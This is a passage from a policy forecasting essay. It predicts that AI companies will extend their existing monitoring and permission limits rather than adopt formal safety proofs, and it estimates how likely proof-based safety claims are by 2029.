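In a crisis, people tend to use the methods they already have. During the pandemic, RECOVERY's fixed randomisation odds worked at least as well as adaptation did. After a serious AI accident, companies would be more likely to extend their existing monitoring and permission limits than to develop a new kind of certificate. A mandate could also come without an accident. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord's framework binding. Binding rules would encourage proofs only if they gave developers credit for them, which the present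 commitments do not.

The main reason to doubt this prediction is that proofs are becoming easier to produce. No law required Anthropic to have Claude verify 123 libraries, but a company may verify software just to reduce bugs, which is different from using a proof to show outsiders that a model is safe. The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2029, at least three of the six companies rest a central safety claim about their most advanced models on a proof, even though no law, contract or major accident has pushed developers towards proofs. Easier proofs would then have led to adoption without outside pressure, which easier simulation never did for RAR. Without such pressure, the chance that at least three companies do this is perhaps 15%.
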